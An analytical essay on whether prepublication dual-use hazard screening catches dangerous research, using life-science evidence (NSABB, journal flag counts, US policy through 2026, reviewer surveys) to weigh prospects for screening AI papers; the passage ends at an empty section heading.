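# Does prepublication screening catch dangerous AI research? Evidence from life-science dual-use review

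## What prepublication hazard screening is and what it has to achieve

Prepublication hazard screening means checking a manuscript, dataset or piece of code for potential misuse before it becomes public. Life-science journals adopted it in 2003 over concerns that a published experiment might help someone make a biological weapon. AI conferences, preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before peer review) and AI companies now use versions of it.

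Prepublication hazard screening in the life sciences catches dangerous research occasionally at best. In *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, Rappert (2014) looked back over a decade of checks and found that publishers, funders and laboratories had rarely flagged anything as a concern. Even more rarely had they judged that the harms of a piece of research outweighed its benefits. Screening of AI papers will probably do no better. Flagging a paper is only one of several steps needed to prevent harm, and much AI work reaches the public without passing an editor.

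### Dual use, DURC and information hazards

Dual-use research is legitimate research that someone could also use to do harm. A study of how a flu strain passes between animals helps the people who plan vaccines, and it might also help someone who wants the strain to spread. Almost everything in biology fits that description, so the category is no use for deciding which papers to hold back. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use research, therefore defined a smaller class called dual-use research of concern (DURC). *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) quotes the definition of DURC as life-science research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, materials or tools that someone could "directly" misuse, posing "a significant threat with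 broad potential consequences" for public health, farming, the environment or national security. The usual example is a pair of papers, submitted in 2011, on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals.

Three qualifiers narrow the definition. "Directly" excludes a basic finding that a weapon-maker could use only after years of further work, and "broad" excludes a poison that threatens a single victim. "On current understanding" excludes any danger that nobody has noticed yet, which is a weakness in a definition meant for people looking for danger. The wording has also become stricter since the 2007 version, quoted by Rappert, which required only "a threat" and not a significant or broad one.

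An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, whether or not that information came from research. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a model of a terrorist attack on the US milk supply. The worry was entirely about what a reader might learn from the analysis, since the modellers had altered no organism. A leaked list of hospitals with unprotected computers would also be an information hazard, though it isn't research. This wider term is often more useful for AI because DURC, by definition, covers only the life sciences.

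### How screening differs from other kinds of review

Peer reviewers judge whether work is sound and worth publishing, and they often screen it for hazards too. The American Society for Microbiology puts checkboxes for this on its referees' forms, according to Science Editor's *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research*. If a referee ticks one, the editor makes sure that someone has considered security. But the two judgments can conflict, because a method's reliability counts in its favor in peer review and also makes it more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

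Research-ethics review mostly covers harm to participants or animals during a study, and it mostly happens before the study starts. A project with no human or animal subjects can pass this review without discussion and still produce hazardous results.

Governments can restrict research by classifying it, which has the force of law. Shea (2003), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, told the US Congress that federal policy used classification to limit the spread of fundamental research results. Imperiale and Casadevall explain that under a 1985 presidential directive, such research is either open or classified, with nothing in between unless export-control law applies. Journal screening is voluntary and tries to provide an option between the two. An American editor who wants to print most of a paper and share the rest with selected readers therefore has little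 legal basis for doing so, as the handling of the H5N1 papers showed.

### From the anthrax letters to the NSABB

Before 2001, Western governments that worried about biological weapons concentrated on who could get hold of pathogens. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and politicians. After that, several papers began to look like security risks. One, from early 2001, described an altered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and in 2002 another team reported making poliovirus by chemical synthesis. George Poste, a former head of research at a drug company who chaired a Defense Department task force on bioterrorism, called on biology to "lose its innocence". The Homeland Security Act of 2002 required agencies to safeguard information that was "sensitive but unclassified", and scientists feared that officials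 would apply the phrase to basic research.

Journal editors were the first to act, with the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Most of the 32 signatories edited journals, including *Nature*, but one was an official of the National Nuclear Security Administration. They agreed that an editor may occasionally conclude that "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits", and that the journal should then have the paper modified or decline to publish it. A news item from the same year, *Scientific publishers consider censoring “dangerous” research*, reported that some saw the statement as a pre-emptive strike against heavy-handed government regulation. Sturloni, in *preventive self governance*, records a kinder reading of it as a manifesto of scientists' sense of responsibility, and both readings could be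 true. The signatories also affirmed a duty to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the work, and left each editor to decide what to do when that detail is dangerous.

Later in 2003 a committee of the US National Academies, under the geneticist Gerald Fink (who had signed the editors' statement), published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The Fink report listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", meaning work that would:

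- make a vaccine ineffective
- give a pathogen resistance to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species it infects
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

Fink's committee wanted existing biosafety bodies to review such projects before they began. Journal editors later used the same list as questions to ask about finished manuscripts. Intervening is harder at that stage because the result already exists and at least the authors know it. The committee also recommended an advisory board, and the government set up the NSABB in 2004. The board first met in 2005 and could give advice but not forbid a journal to publish.

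### The US policy now in force

Federal rules came later and dealt mainly with the research itself. The 2012 policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. It called for a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, but Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) complained in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that it did not indicate how to quantify risks or benefits. A 2014 policy set out the duties of research institutions, and guidance from 2017 dealt with potential pandemic pathogens. In May 2024, a single policy took over the oversight under all three. COGR, an association of research institutions, said the new policy "vastly" expanded the range of agents and experiments that needed review.

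Institutions had prepared to start applying the 2024 policy on 6 May 2025, the date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

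The United States Government (2026) issued the current policy, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. It replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents, and its working category is "dangerous gain-of-function research" rather than DURC. This category covers work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The policy bars federal funding for such work, but research that only might fit the description can receive funds after an independent body has reviewed it. Most of the seven outcomes are recognisable from the Fink list, with additions such as recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. The policy no longer uses a fixed list of agents.

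The federal policy leaves prepublication screening up to journals. It says they "should consider" setting up review procedures and that editors "could consider" stricter review for relevant manuscripts. The prohibition doesn't cover purely computational work, including software that designs biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. The policy lists information hazards among the possible harms but doesn't define them, and it gives AI conferences very little guidance on what to withhold.

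The American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy's breadth and warned that shutting down such broadly defined categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, also took time to set its own requirements. Its 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept all potentially dangerous projects paused until those requirements were in place, with guidance due by mid-November.

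### What a review can lead to

When the NSABB brought journal editors together in January 2011, the policies they compared offered four courses: publish as is, cut the harmful details, publish with a commentary, or reject. Delay and managed access belong on the list as well, which gives six possible outcomes:

- publish the paper unchanged
- publish it with added context, such as an editorial (the milk-supply paper had one)
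- redact it, that is, publish it with the sensitive details removed
- delay it, for instance until a treatment or a software fix exists
- arrange managed access, which withholds the details from the public and gives them to vetted applicants
- reject it

A rejected author can send the paper to another journal. *Science Editor* reports that the editors at the meeting could not settle whether one editor should then warn another and left it to be decided case by case. Almost everyone present thought a single framework for all journals would be problematic.

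### The argument for screening in five premises

People who defend screening as a way to prevent misuse rely on five linked premises about any given dangerous paper, usually without stating them.

1. The paper passes through the screen. In 2003 Times Higher Education (2003) already pointed out that journal review cannot stop researchers from publishing on the internet themselves. Imperiale and Casadevall add preprint servers, and journals that will print nearly anything for a fee.

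2. A reviewer recognises the danger. The same two microbiologists sat on the NSABB for nine years, and they concede that judging what one can "reasonably" anticipate is beyond most scientists, reviewers and editors. That is a frank verdict on a definition their own board wrote.

3. The venue acts. Faced with worrying influenza papers, American editors have almost always published in full, typically after asking for more about safety precautions and often with an editorial alongside.

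4. The withheld content stays out of reach. It may leak, or a competent reader may reconstruct it from what did appear. The paper may come out at another venue, which is called displacement. There is also an attention hazard, the risk that a warning or restriction itself points malicious actors to the idea.

5. A malicious actor would otherwise have used the paper, and could not have got the same help elsewhere. This is counterfactual uptake. Where it is missing, a screen can work perfectly and prevent nothing.

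Screening prevents a misuse only if all five premises hold, so their chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The chance of preventing a misuse is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If reviewers recognised every dangerous paper and nothing else changed, that chance would rise only to 24%. A single unlikely premise has a larger effect. If only one dangerous paper in ten goes through a screen, and the other four premises stay at 70%, the chance falls to about 2.4%.

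These numbers are made up, and the real ones will be less even. An obvious danger is easier both to recognise and to act on, so the chances of success at each step tend to rise and fall together from paper to paper. The fourth premise can also hold in part, because keeping a detail hidden for a year may give others time to prepare a defence. Even a 17% chance of preventing harm can justify screening if the harm is large enough and the check takes few resources. But the arithmetic shows that good performance at one step is not evidence that the whole chain works.

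### Other things people want from screening

The chain tests only one aim, preventing misuse. From early on the NSABB also wanted to raise awareness, and the editors at the 2011 meeting hoped that authors and referees would learn to think about misuse well before submission. Imperiale and Casadevall doubt that a risk-benefit analysis will produce a number anyone trusts, but they value it because the discussion may improve experimental design and safety protocols and because it shows the public that scientists are acting responsibly. Officials make a similar claim for federal oversight in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the official summary of the 2026 policy, which promises to "restore public trust". Another aim in 2003 was arguably to avoid regulation.

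A screen could achieve all of these aims without ever stopping an attack, so it matters which aim a defender has in mind. A finding that screening stops few papers does not weaken the case for it as education. Trust is more fragile, because it seems unlikely to last if the public believes that the screen catches dangerous papers and it doesn't.

### How to count hits and misses

A screen sorts papers into flagged and unflagged, and each paper is in fact either dangerous or harmless. Here is an invented year at a venue that receives 10,000 papers:

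| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 (correct flags) | 100 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 3 (false negatives) | 9,890 (correct passes) |

The base rate is the share of submitted papers that are dangerous, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The flag rate is the share that the screen marks for closer review, dangerous or not, here 107 in 10,000, or about 1.1%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous papers that the screen flags, here 7 out of 10. A false positive is a harmless paper that the screen flags. A false negative is a dangerous paper that gets through, either because the screen doesn't flag it or because the closer review clears it by mistake, so a process whose screen has 100% sensitivity can still let dangerous papers through. The table doesn't include dangerous papers that never reach the venue.

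Even with this fairly good screen, only about one flagged paper in fifteen is dangerous, because harmless papers are so much more common. Editors who see fourteen false alarms for every dangerous paper may well stop taking flags seriously.

The flag rate is also the easiest of these figures to publish and the easiest to misread. Suppose the venue had received 40 dangerous papers instead of 10, and the screen had still flagged 7 of them along with 100 harmless ones. The flag rate would still be 1.1%, but sensitivity would fall from 70% to under 18%. An outsider who sees only the number of flags cannot tell these two years apart. Someone has to recheck the papers the screen passed.

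## How often life-science review has flagged or stopped a paper

Life-science publishers that have kept count report flagging a few papers in every ten thousand, and they have stopped almost none of those. Few such counts exist, and Rappert gathered most of them in 2014. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) added a figure from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), and Harris, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, supplied an NIH table of every manuscript the NSABB had reviewed (2016).

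| Who screened | Period | Out of how many | Marked for closer review | Stopped on security grounds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals | after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts (a sample) | 3 | not given | Rappert |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0 | Rappert |
| Nine ASM journals | yearly, as of March 2017 | not given | 0.04% "mention DURC agents" | 0% | National Academies |
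| Wellcome Trust | to end of 2006 | not given | 3 grant proposals | 0 | Rappert |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | not given | 2 grant proposals | 0 | Rappert |
| NIH | early 2012 | 785 projects on high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 10 | not given | Rappert |
| NSABB | 2005 to mid-2016 | only what agencies sent it | 6 manuscripts | 0 | Harris |

ASM's early count works out at about 2 papers in 10,000 and Nature's at about 4. The ASM figure is less well supported, because Rappert gives no source for it and doesn't explain how the sample was chosen, whereas he takes the Nature figure from a 2012 report by the Royal Society, Britain's science academy. However, ASM did set up formal screening procedures at all 11 of the journals it then published, according to the Online Ethics Center.

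The 2017 figure from ASM probably isn't another measurement of the same thing. Taken literally, it means that only 4 manuscripts in 10,000 mentioned any agent on the federal list, which included the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. That is implausibly low for microbiology journals. ASM may have counted something narrower, such as manuscripts its staff had marked for a closer look. The 2017 figure appears to be the newest count any publisher has released.

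The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, adopted its review procedure in 2005. By the end of 2006 it had flagged three proposals and judged that, on balance, none posed a concern. It later flagged two more and rejected both because the science was weak. These figures don't give a flag rate without the total number of applications.

NIH's ten DURC projects were 1.3% of its total, more than thirty times Nature's rate, but that total included only work on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. All ten were among the 381 projects at outside institutions, and none were among the 404 in NIH's own laboratories. If both groups had had the same chance of a DURC label, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. Either NIH's own scientists did less dangerous work with the same agents, or the people judging the two groups applied different standards.

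The NSABB's total measures how often government agencies asked for advice, so it is weak evidence of how many worrying papers there were. Agencies sent the board three manuscripts in the autumn of 2005 and three more in November 2011. They sent no others between autumn 2005 and July 2016. Journals published all six, although the board had at first advised redacting two.

### What the counts leave out

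A count of rejections leaves out papers that were published after an editor intervened. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have several times persuaded authors to redact or modify details. Rappert wrote that no formal civilian review since 2003 appeared to have found that risks outweighed benefits. Harris knew of two rejections over roughly the same period, and of two papers that a journal printed without their genetic sequence data.

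Most journals have no figures on flagged papers because they have no procedure for reviewing dual-use risk. Harris cites a 2011 survey of 127 editors at about 292 life-science journals. Only 11 said their journal had a written policy on dual-use papers, and nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one. Yet nearly three quarters of the editors agreed they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity. A decade later, Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, still found written policies at only a minority of journals. Minari, Yoshizawa and Shinomiya (2020), in *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation*, add that most journals do not always look carefully for such problems. The published counts therefore come from publishers that took dual-use risk unusually seriously, and the flag rate across the literature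 is probably lower.

### How ASM screens a manuscript

ASM has the best-documented procedure. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how its journals, by then 16 of them, handle a submission:

1. Software searches the text for the names of select agents (pathogens and toxins on a US government control list) and for other words and phrases of concern.
2. People assess the manuscript's dual-use potential with a set of questions. ASM added such questions to its referees' form in 2007.
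3. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief looks at the paper.
4. The editor-in-chief can pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB.

Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023) describe the last steps in *The Biorisk Management Casebook*. Editorial staff, referees and individual journal editors can alert the editor-in-chief. The committee can consult outside specialists. It decides by majority vote whether to publish and with what changes, so one worried member cannot hold up a paper the others support. Reviewers at *Science*, by comparison, aim for consensus.

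The first two checks run in parallel, so a dangerous paper has to get past both. If each catches half of the dangerous papers, and they fail independently, together they catch 75%. The later steps run in series, and the reviewer at each step can clear the paper. If the editor-in-chief and the committee each recognise 80% of the dangerous papers that reach them, the share caught falls from 75% to 48%. These percentages are illustrative, but in any screen with this structure, adding checks at the start catches more dangerous papers, while adding reviews afterwards reduces both false alarms and correct catches.

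Gordon and colleagues report that, by February 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with accompanying editorials. Few publishers could match ASM's expertise, since several of its staff had served on the NSABB. Greene and colleagues found that organisations with access to such expertise considered themselves fortunate and doubted that others could get it. ASM's committee knew the official definition of DURC well, so ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain why it withheld nothing.

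### Four explanations for the low numbers

According to the National Academies, some people conclude from the NSABB's six manuscripts that there is no significant problem, while others conclude that nobody is identifying the problematic research. The Academies don't choose between these views, because nobody collects data across journals on papers rejected or modified over dual-use concerns. Reviewers may also recognise dangerous papers but set a very high bar for acting on them, or risky work may stop before anyone writes it up.

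Harris thinks, based on the record to date, that dangerous papers really are rare and that their number will stay relatively small. The NSABB likewise predicted in 2007 that "few" cases would meet its definition, partly because reviewers had found so few until then. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the record comes from the same screens whose performance is in doubt. A screen that missed every dangerous paper would produce an even more reassuring record.

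Rappert also argues that the rarity of flags does not show that dangerous research is rare, and this argument does not depend on how good the screens are. After 2001 the US government increased its spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars, much of it in civilian laboratories. That money funded the kind of work most likely to cause concern. If flags tracked danger, there should have been many more of them, but people went on citing the same handful of experiments.

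Reviewers seem to overlook some dual-use risks. The Australian scientists behind the 2001 mousepox paper have said that earlier work by others, and later work of their own, also indicated how to make viruses more lethal. Those studies attracted little attention, so scrutiny seems to have followed publicity, at least in that case. Musunuri and colleagues are unsure whether any kind of peer review reliably identifies dual-use risks.

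There is good evidence that reviewers set a high bar for restricting a paper. Harris points out that everyone US policy expects to judge a paper has an interest in publishing it. Researchers need publications, members of institutional committees may not want to obstruct a colleague who could later obstruct them, and editors see restriction as an attack on a basic principle of science. Funding agencies may be reluctant to restrict work they paid for. Even the NSABB gets its staff and money from NIH, which sponsors much of the research in question. Imperiale and Casadevall note in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that the open-or-classified rule in US policy also favors publication.

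The wording of a journal's rule could also affect how often papers are stopped. Under the 2003 editors' statement, an editor withholds a paper after concluding that its harm outweighs its benefit. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, requires the benefit to outweigh the risk before hazardous information can be published. When nobody can estimate the harm or the benefit, the 2003 wording therefore favours publication, while Springer's favours refusal. Judging by the counts, editors have mostly acted in line with the 2003 wording.

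One survey supports the idea that risky work stops before it reaches a journal. In 2007, nearly one in six respondents to a survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. The changes included whether they did a project, whom they worked with and how they communicated it. But only 16% of the people surveyed completed the questionnaire, and they may have been the ones already concerned about the issue. Formal review before submission doesn't seem to stop much work. Greene and colleagues found that organisations almost never reject a research proposal outright and instead work with the researchers so that the project can go ahead. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that scientists do carry out and report work that meets the DURC definition, and that the journal is often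 the last filter. This looks like the weakest of the four explanations, though private self-censorship could still partly explain why so few papers are flagged.

Nature's editors flagged 28 of 74,000 submissions and rejected none of the 28. A high bar for rejection can explain why they rejected none, but it explains much less of why they flagged so few, because flagging a paper requires only that someone notice a possible problem. Either dangerous papers must be rare by the time they reach a journal, or reviewers must be missing them. Zero rejections out of 28 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the editors rejected one flagged paper in ten on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting none of the 28.

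### Rappert's explanation

Rappert thinks that the way institutions set up their reviews makes them very unlikely to find a risk unacceptable. One reason he gives is that reviewers nearly always assess a single paper or proposal. Research accumulates in small steps, so anyone who defends a worrying paper can usually point to an earlier one that already suggested the same thing. The new contribution then looks too small to restrict. A research programme could pass ten reviews this way and arrive at work that no reviewer would have approved at the start. Rappert's example is the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, published in 2005 after a long line of funded and published studies. A funder could have asked much earlier whether to support that line of work at all.

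Reviewing papers one at a time also draws attention to the newest and most sophisticated work. Few people can reproduce such work, which gives reviewers another reason to doubt that anyone will misuse it. Older techniques that are becoming cheap and widely available get less scrutiny, even though more people could use them.

The reviewer then has to estimate the risk. The standard method is to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. Here the event is someone using the paper to build a weapon, with the person, the weapon and the time all unspecified, and the harm depends on what defences exist by then. Rappert says reviewers often work in "ignorance", meaning they lack both the information and a method for using it.

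Rappert also finds a bias in how reviewers weigh risks against benefits. They ask for evidence of risk but assume that research will bring benefits. They also tend to assume that information cannot be contained once it exists, which makes any restriction look futile. A danger can even count in a paper's favour, because defenders can learn from an alarming result what to prepare for, and the result justifies more research. Under these conditions, he writes, it is "highly unlikely that expected risks would ever outweigh anticipated benefits".

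Few institutions publish the outcomes of their reviews, so a reviewer who wrongly cleared a paper in 2005 would have had little chance to learn from the mistake by 2010. As a remedy, Rappert proposes judging whole lines of research and requiring reviewers to state their starting assumptions, including who has to prove what. He also wants the public to take part.

Later writers have addressed parts of this argument more often than the whole. Harris acknowledges the conflicts of interest but takes the low numbers largely at face value. Imperiale and Casadevall come closer to Rappert's position. They wrote in 2015 that the dual-use label had not clearly identified the research that needs extra scrutiny, which was its purpose. The rejections and redactions Harris lists show that the balance can occasionally favour withholding, so "ever" is too strong.

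A more basic objection is that the presumption in favour of publishing might be correct. If open publication nearly always does more good than harm, a well-run review would approve nearly everything, and its results would look just like the ones Rappert finds suspicious. He shows that no one could have learned from the reviews whether the presumption is correct. He does not show that dangerous papers got through, and could not have done so from the counts he collected.

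### Evidence that would separate the explanations

To learn whether dangerous papers are rare or the screen is missing them, independent experts would have to recheck papers that it passed. If one passed paper in 10,000 is dangerous, they would need to read about 30,000 chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding a dangerous one. They could reduce the reading by concentrating on riskier fields such as virology, or by using software for a first pass, as in the 2026 machine screening of the preprint server bioRxiv. They could also submit test manuscripts with known problems and count how many the journal flags. This would measure the screen's sensitivity directly, but editors would need to agree to it, and someone would have to write convincing test papers that were not themselves hazardous.

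A different test is needed to judge how high editors set the threshold for stopping a paper. A panel with no stake in publication could reassess papers that a journal had flagged and then cleared, without knowing what the editors had decided. If the panel would have withheld many of them, the editors' high threshold would explain much of why so few papers are stopped. If it agreed with the editors, researchers should return to the papers that nobody flagged.

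To count work that stops before a paper is submitted, someone would have to follow projects from first proposal to publication and log each change that a researcher or funder made for security reasons. A 2012 federal policy was a small step in this direction. It required agencies to regularly review their research on certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins, partly to collect information. In 2014, Rappert could not tell what the agencies would release.

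### What the base rate does to reviewers' workload

Suppose that journals receive 40,000 papers, of which four (1 in 10,000) are dangerous. A screen with 80% sensitivity catches 3.2 of them on average. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 39,996 harmless papers, it raises about 400 false alarms. The table compares these results with those of the same screen when dangerous papers are ten times as common.

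| | 1 in 10,000 dangerous | 1 in 1,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous papers | 4 | 40 |
| Caught | 3.2 | 32 |
| Missed | 0.8 | 8 |
| False alarms | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged papers per dangerous paper caught | 126 | 13.5 |

If an expert needs two hours for each flagged paper, review takes about 806 hours at the lower base rate, or some 250 hours for each dangerous paper caught. At the higher base rate, it takes about 863 hours, or 27 hours for each one caught, but eight dangerous papers get through instead of about one. The total time depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Cutting that rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the work at the lower base rate by about 90%.

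*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in August 2026, recommends that research institutions review low-risk projects quickly and assess high-consequence work more fully, partly to reduce fatigue and bottlenecks. ASM's procedure is similar, in that software screens every paper and the committee sees very few. The quick first review is the weak point, because a paper that passes it will never reach the experts. Greene and colleagues describe a trade-off between screening fast and catching unusual cases that don't fit existing categories.

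Real journals have avoided the 400 false alarms by flagging very few papers. At Nature's rate, 40,000 submissions would produce about 15 flags, and at ASM's early rate 7 or 8. Fifteen flags would be enough if only four papers were dangerous, but if 40 were, even a screen with no false alarms would catch at most 15 of them (38%), or about 19% at ASM's rate. At Nature's flag rate, screening could therefore catch every dangerous paper only if fewer than about 1 submission in 2,600 was dangerous.

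## Whether reviewers can recognise a dangerous paper

Most reviewers can tell whether a paper's science is sound but not whether it would help an attacker. Judging that requires knowing who might misuse the paper and what those people could already find elsewhere, and scientists rarely learn much about either. AI conferences are no better equipped to judge this, because their review forms have no category for biological or cyber misuse.

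### Three kinds of expertise

A reviewer needs scientific knowledge to tell whether a result is real, how hard it would be to repeat and what it could lead to. The reviewer also needs to know who might want to cause harm, what they already have and where they are stuck. A paper on altering a pathogen is no use to a group that doesn't have the pathogen, while a group stuck on one practical step might gain more from a routine methods paper than from a famous discovery. Finally, the reviewer has to know what an attacker could already find in journals, theses, patents and online, because withholding a detail achieves little if it is already public.

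A paper's scientific interest can be a poor guide to whether an attacker would use it. In 1984 a cult in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars with a common food-poisoning bacterium. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more ambitious plans, failed in its attempts to obtain and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, reports that some researchers want more attention paid to such low-tech threats. Rappert adds that using research often takes practical skill that the paper doesn't convey.

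Reviewers' knowledge of threats also goes out of date. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without access. A reviewer who learned a decade ago what amateurs could do may now underestimate them.

### The mousepox paper

The 2001 mousepox paper shows how a good virologist could misjudge whether a paper is dangerous. The Australian team accidentally made a deadlier mousepox virus while trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. The *Journal of Virology*, which published the result, could easily find referees able to check the experiment, but the worry was that someone might use the same approach to make smallpox deadlier.

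How much that matters depends on whether anyone hostile has smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories. Holtcamp points out that neither the researchers nor the editors could see classified information about this. Two referees who agreed on all the virology could reasonably disagree about whether to publish the paper, if one thought that no hostile group had the virus and the other suspected a government of keeping a secret stock.

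The public record was just as hard to assess. To check the team's claim that earlier work already suggested the same conclusion, a referee would have to know the earlier papers and judge whether an outsider would have seen the connection. Specialists may well overestimate how much outsiders would see, because a hint that is obvious to them can mean nothing to anyone else. They may also approve a review article that contains no new science but puts scattered results in one place.

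Security clearance gives reviewers only limited help in recognising a dangerous paper. Members of the NSABB hold "Secret" clearance, and the board still reversed its advice on the H5N1 papers within four months. Reviewers with access to secret files would still lack the method for judging misuse that Rappert found missing. The files may also contain little information about attackers, since there have been few biological attacks to learn from.

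Any reviewer would miss some dangers. In 1943 a botany student, Arthur Galston, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers later used it to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Holtcamp thinks a dual-use screen would probably have let the thesis through, which would have been correct under the DURC definition because nobody could reasonably have anticipated the use.

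### What editors and scientists know about misuse

David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% (about 12) had a written policy on dual-use papers and 5.8% (about 9) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years, according to Holtcamp. One editor had never heard the term "dual-use" but had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use. Another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. The 5.8% therefore includes only journals whose editors recognised a dual-use paper, and some editors did not know what to look for.

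In their 2011 survey of 127 editors, Patrone, Resnik and Chin found that only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review and that none had ever refused a paper on those grounds. Harris uses the figure of 11 both for editors with such experience and for journals with a written policy, so Resnik's 7.7% is the safer estimate of how common policies were. About a third of the editors agreed that national security might require some sort of censorship.

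Scientists were no better prepared than editors. Between 2004 and 2008, British researchers held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Harris reports that very few had thought about how someone might misuse their work, or believed that research like theirs could contribute to biological threats. The attendees were not a random sample, but there is no obvious reason they would be less aware than scientists who stayed away. When a National Academies committee surveyed scientists in 2007, it was not certain that respondents would know what "dual use research of concern" meant.

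In the newest survey, *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) found much the same. They emailed 347 researchers at a prestigious US university in early 2022 and analysed 127 responses (coincidentally the same number as in the editors' survey). They asked most participants about just one of three risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of material from the lab, or the release of information that others could misuse. While 70% had been trained on accidents, only 13% had been trained on deliberate misuse and 7% on information release. These groups are small, and the 7% is probably two people. When asked about misuse or information release, students, postdocs and staff most often answered that they had never considered the risk in connection with their own lab. Yet 93% of those asked accepted at least some unofficial responsibility for the risks of releasing information.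 Most respondents worked with fairly low-risk organisms, which may partly excuse the neglect.

Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how burdensome it would be to deal with information risks at different stages of a project. The average rose from 2.4 at the design stage to 3.3 during writing and publication. Journals therefore raise these risks when scientists find them most burdensome to deal with.

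Universities often leave such questions to their biosafety staff, who mostly work on preventing accidents. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) surveyed these professionals in the United States. Of the 295 who said how they divided their time, 205 spent roughly three quarters or more of it on biosafety, while only 17 spent that much on biosecurity, which includes preventing theft and deliberate misuse. Ronald Atlas, a biologist who helped write the Fink report, told Holtcamp that university biosafety committees "don't think about dual use, just biosafety".

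All these surveys measured awareness, training or policy, and none tested whether people could pick out the dangerous papers from a set. A referee who has never thought about misuse might do quite well if given the right question on a form. Testing this would be difficult because experts don't agree on which papers are dangerous. Greene, Relman and Palmer cite a study, then forthcoming, in which experts disagreed widely about how much of synthetic biology has dual-use potential.

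### Conflicts of interest

Even a reviewer who sees a danger may have reasons to play it down. Harris argues that authors, institutions, editors and funders all have an interest in publication, and this has some support. Only seven participants in Greene, Relman and Palmer's survey thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider risks, and most thought these pressures discouraged it. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, said in an interview with Holtcamp that pathogen researchers have shown that "left to their own devices, they will disregard the public interest", and that oversight therefore has to come from the public and policymakers.

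Reviewers from outside the field may lack the knowledge to judge a paper. An intelligence analyst who is an expert on terrorist groups may not be able to tell a real advance in virology from an artefact of one laboratory's methods. Officials also have a personal reason to favour blocking papers, because letting through one that terrorists later use could end their careers, while blocking a harmless one will probably have no consequences for them. The US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish the milk-supply paper, but the journal published it. Still, security experts don't always favour restriction. Rappert notes that some of the strongest warnings about harm to science have come from people one would expect to find on the security side.

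The conflict of interest explains why reviewers might clear a paper they are worried about, but it is less helpful in explaining why they don't worry in the first place. Reviewers often gain nothing from a rival's publication, and even one with no stake in the outcome would not have known who possessed the smallpox virus.

Several proposals call for reviewers who are both independent and knowledgeable. A centre at the University of Maryland proposed independent peer review by people with scientific and security expertise. Two former NSABB members, whose proposal Harris describes, called for an international group of scientists "free of conflicts of interest" to decide alongside security experts. Such scientists would be hard to find, because those who know a field well enough to judge its newest papers usually work in it and depend on the same funders and journals as the authors.

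### Committees, advice points and checklists

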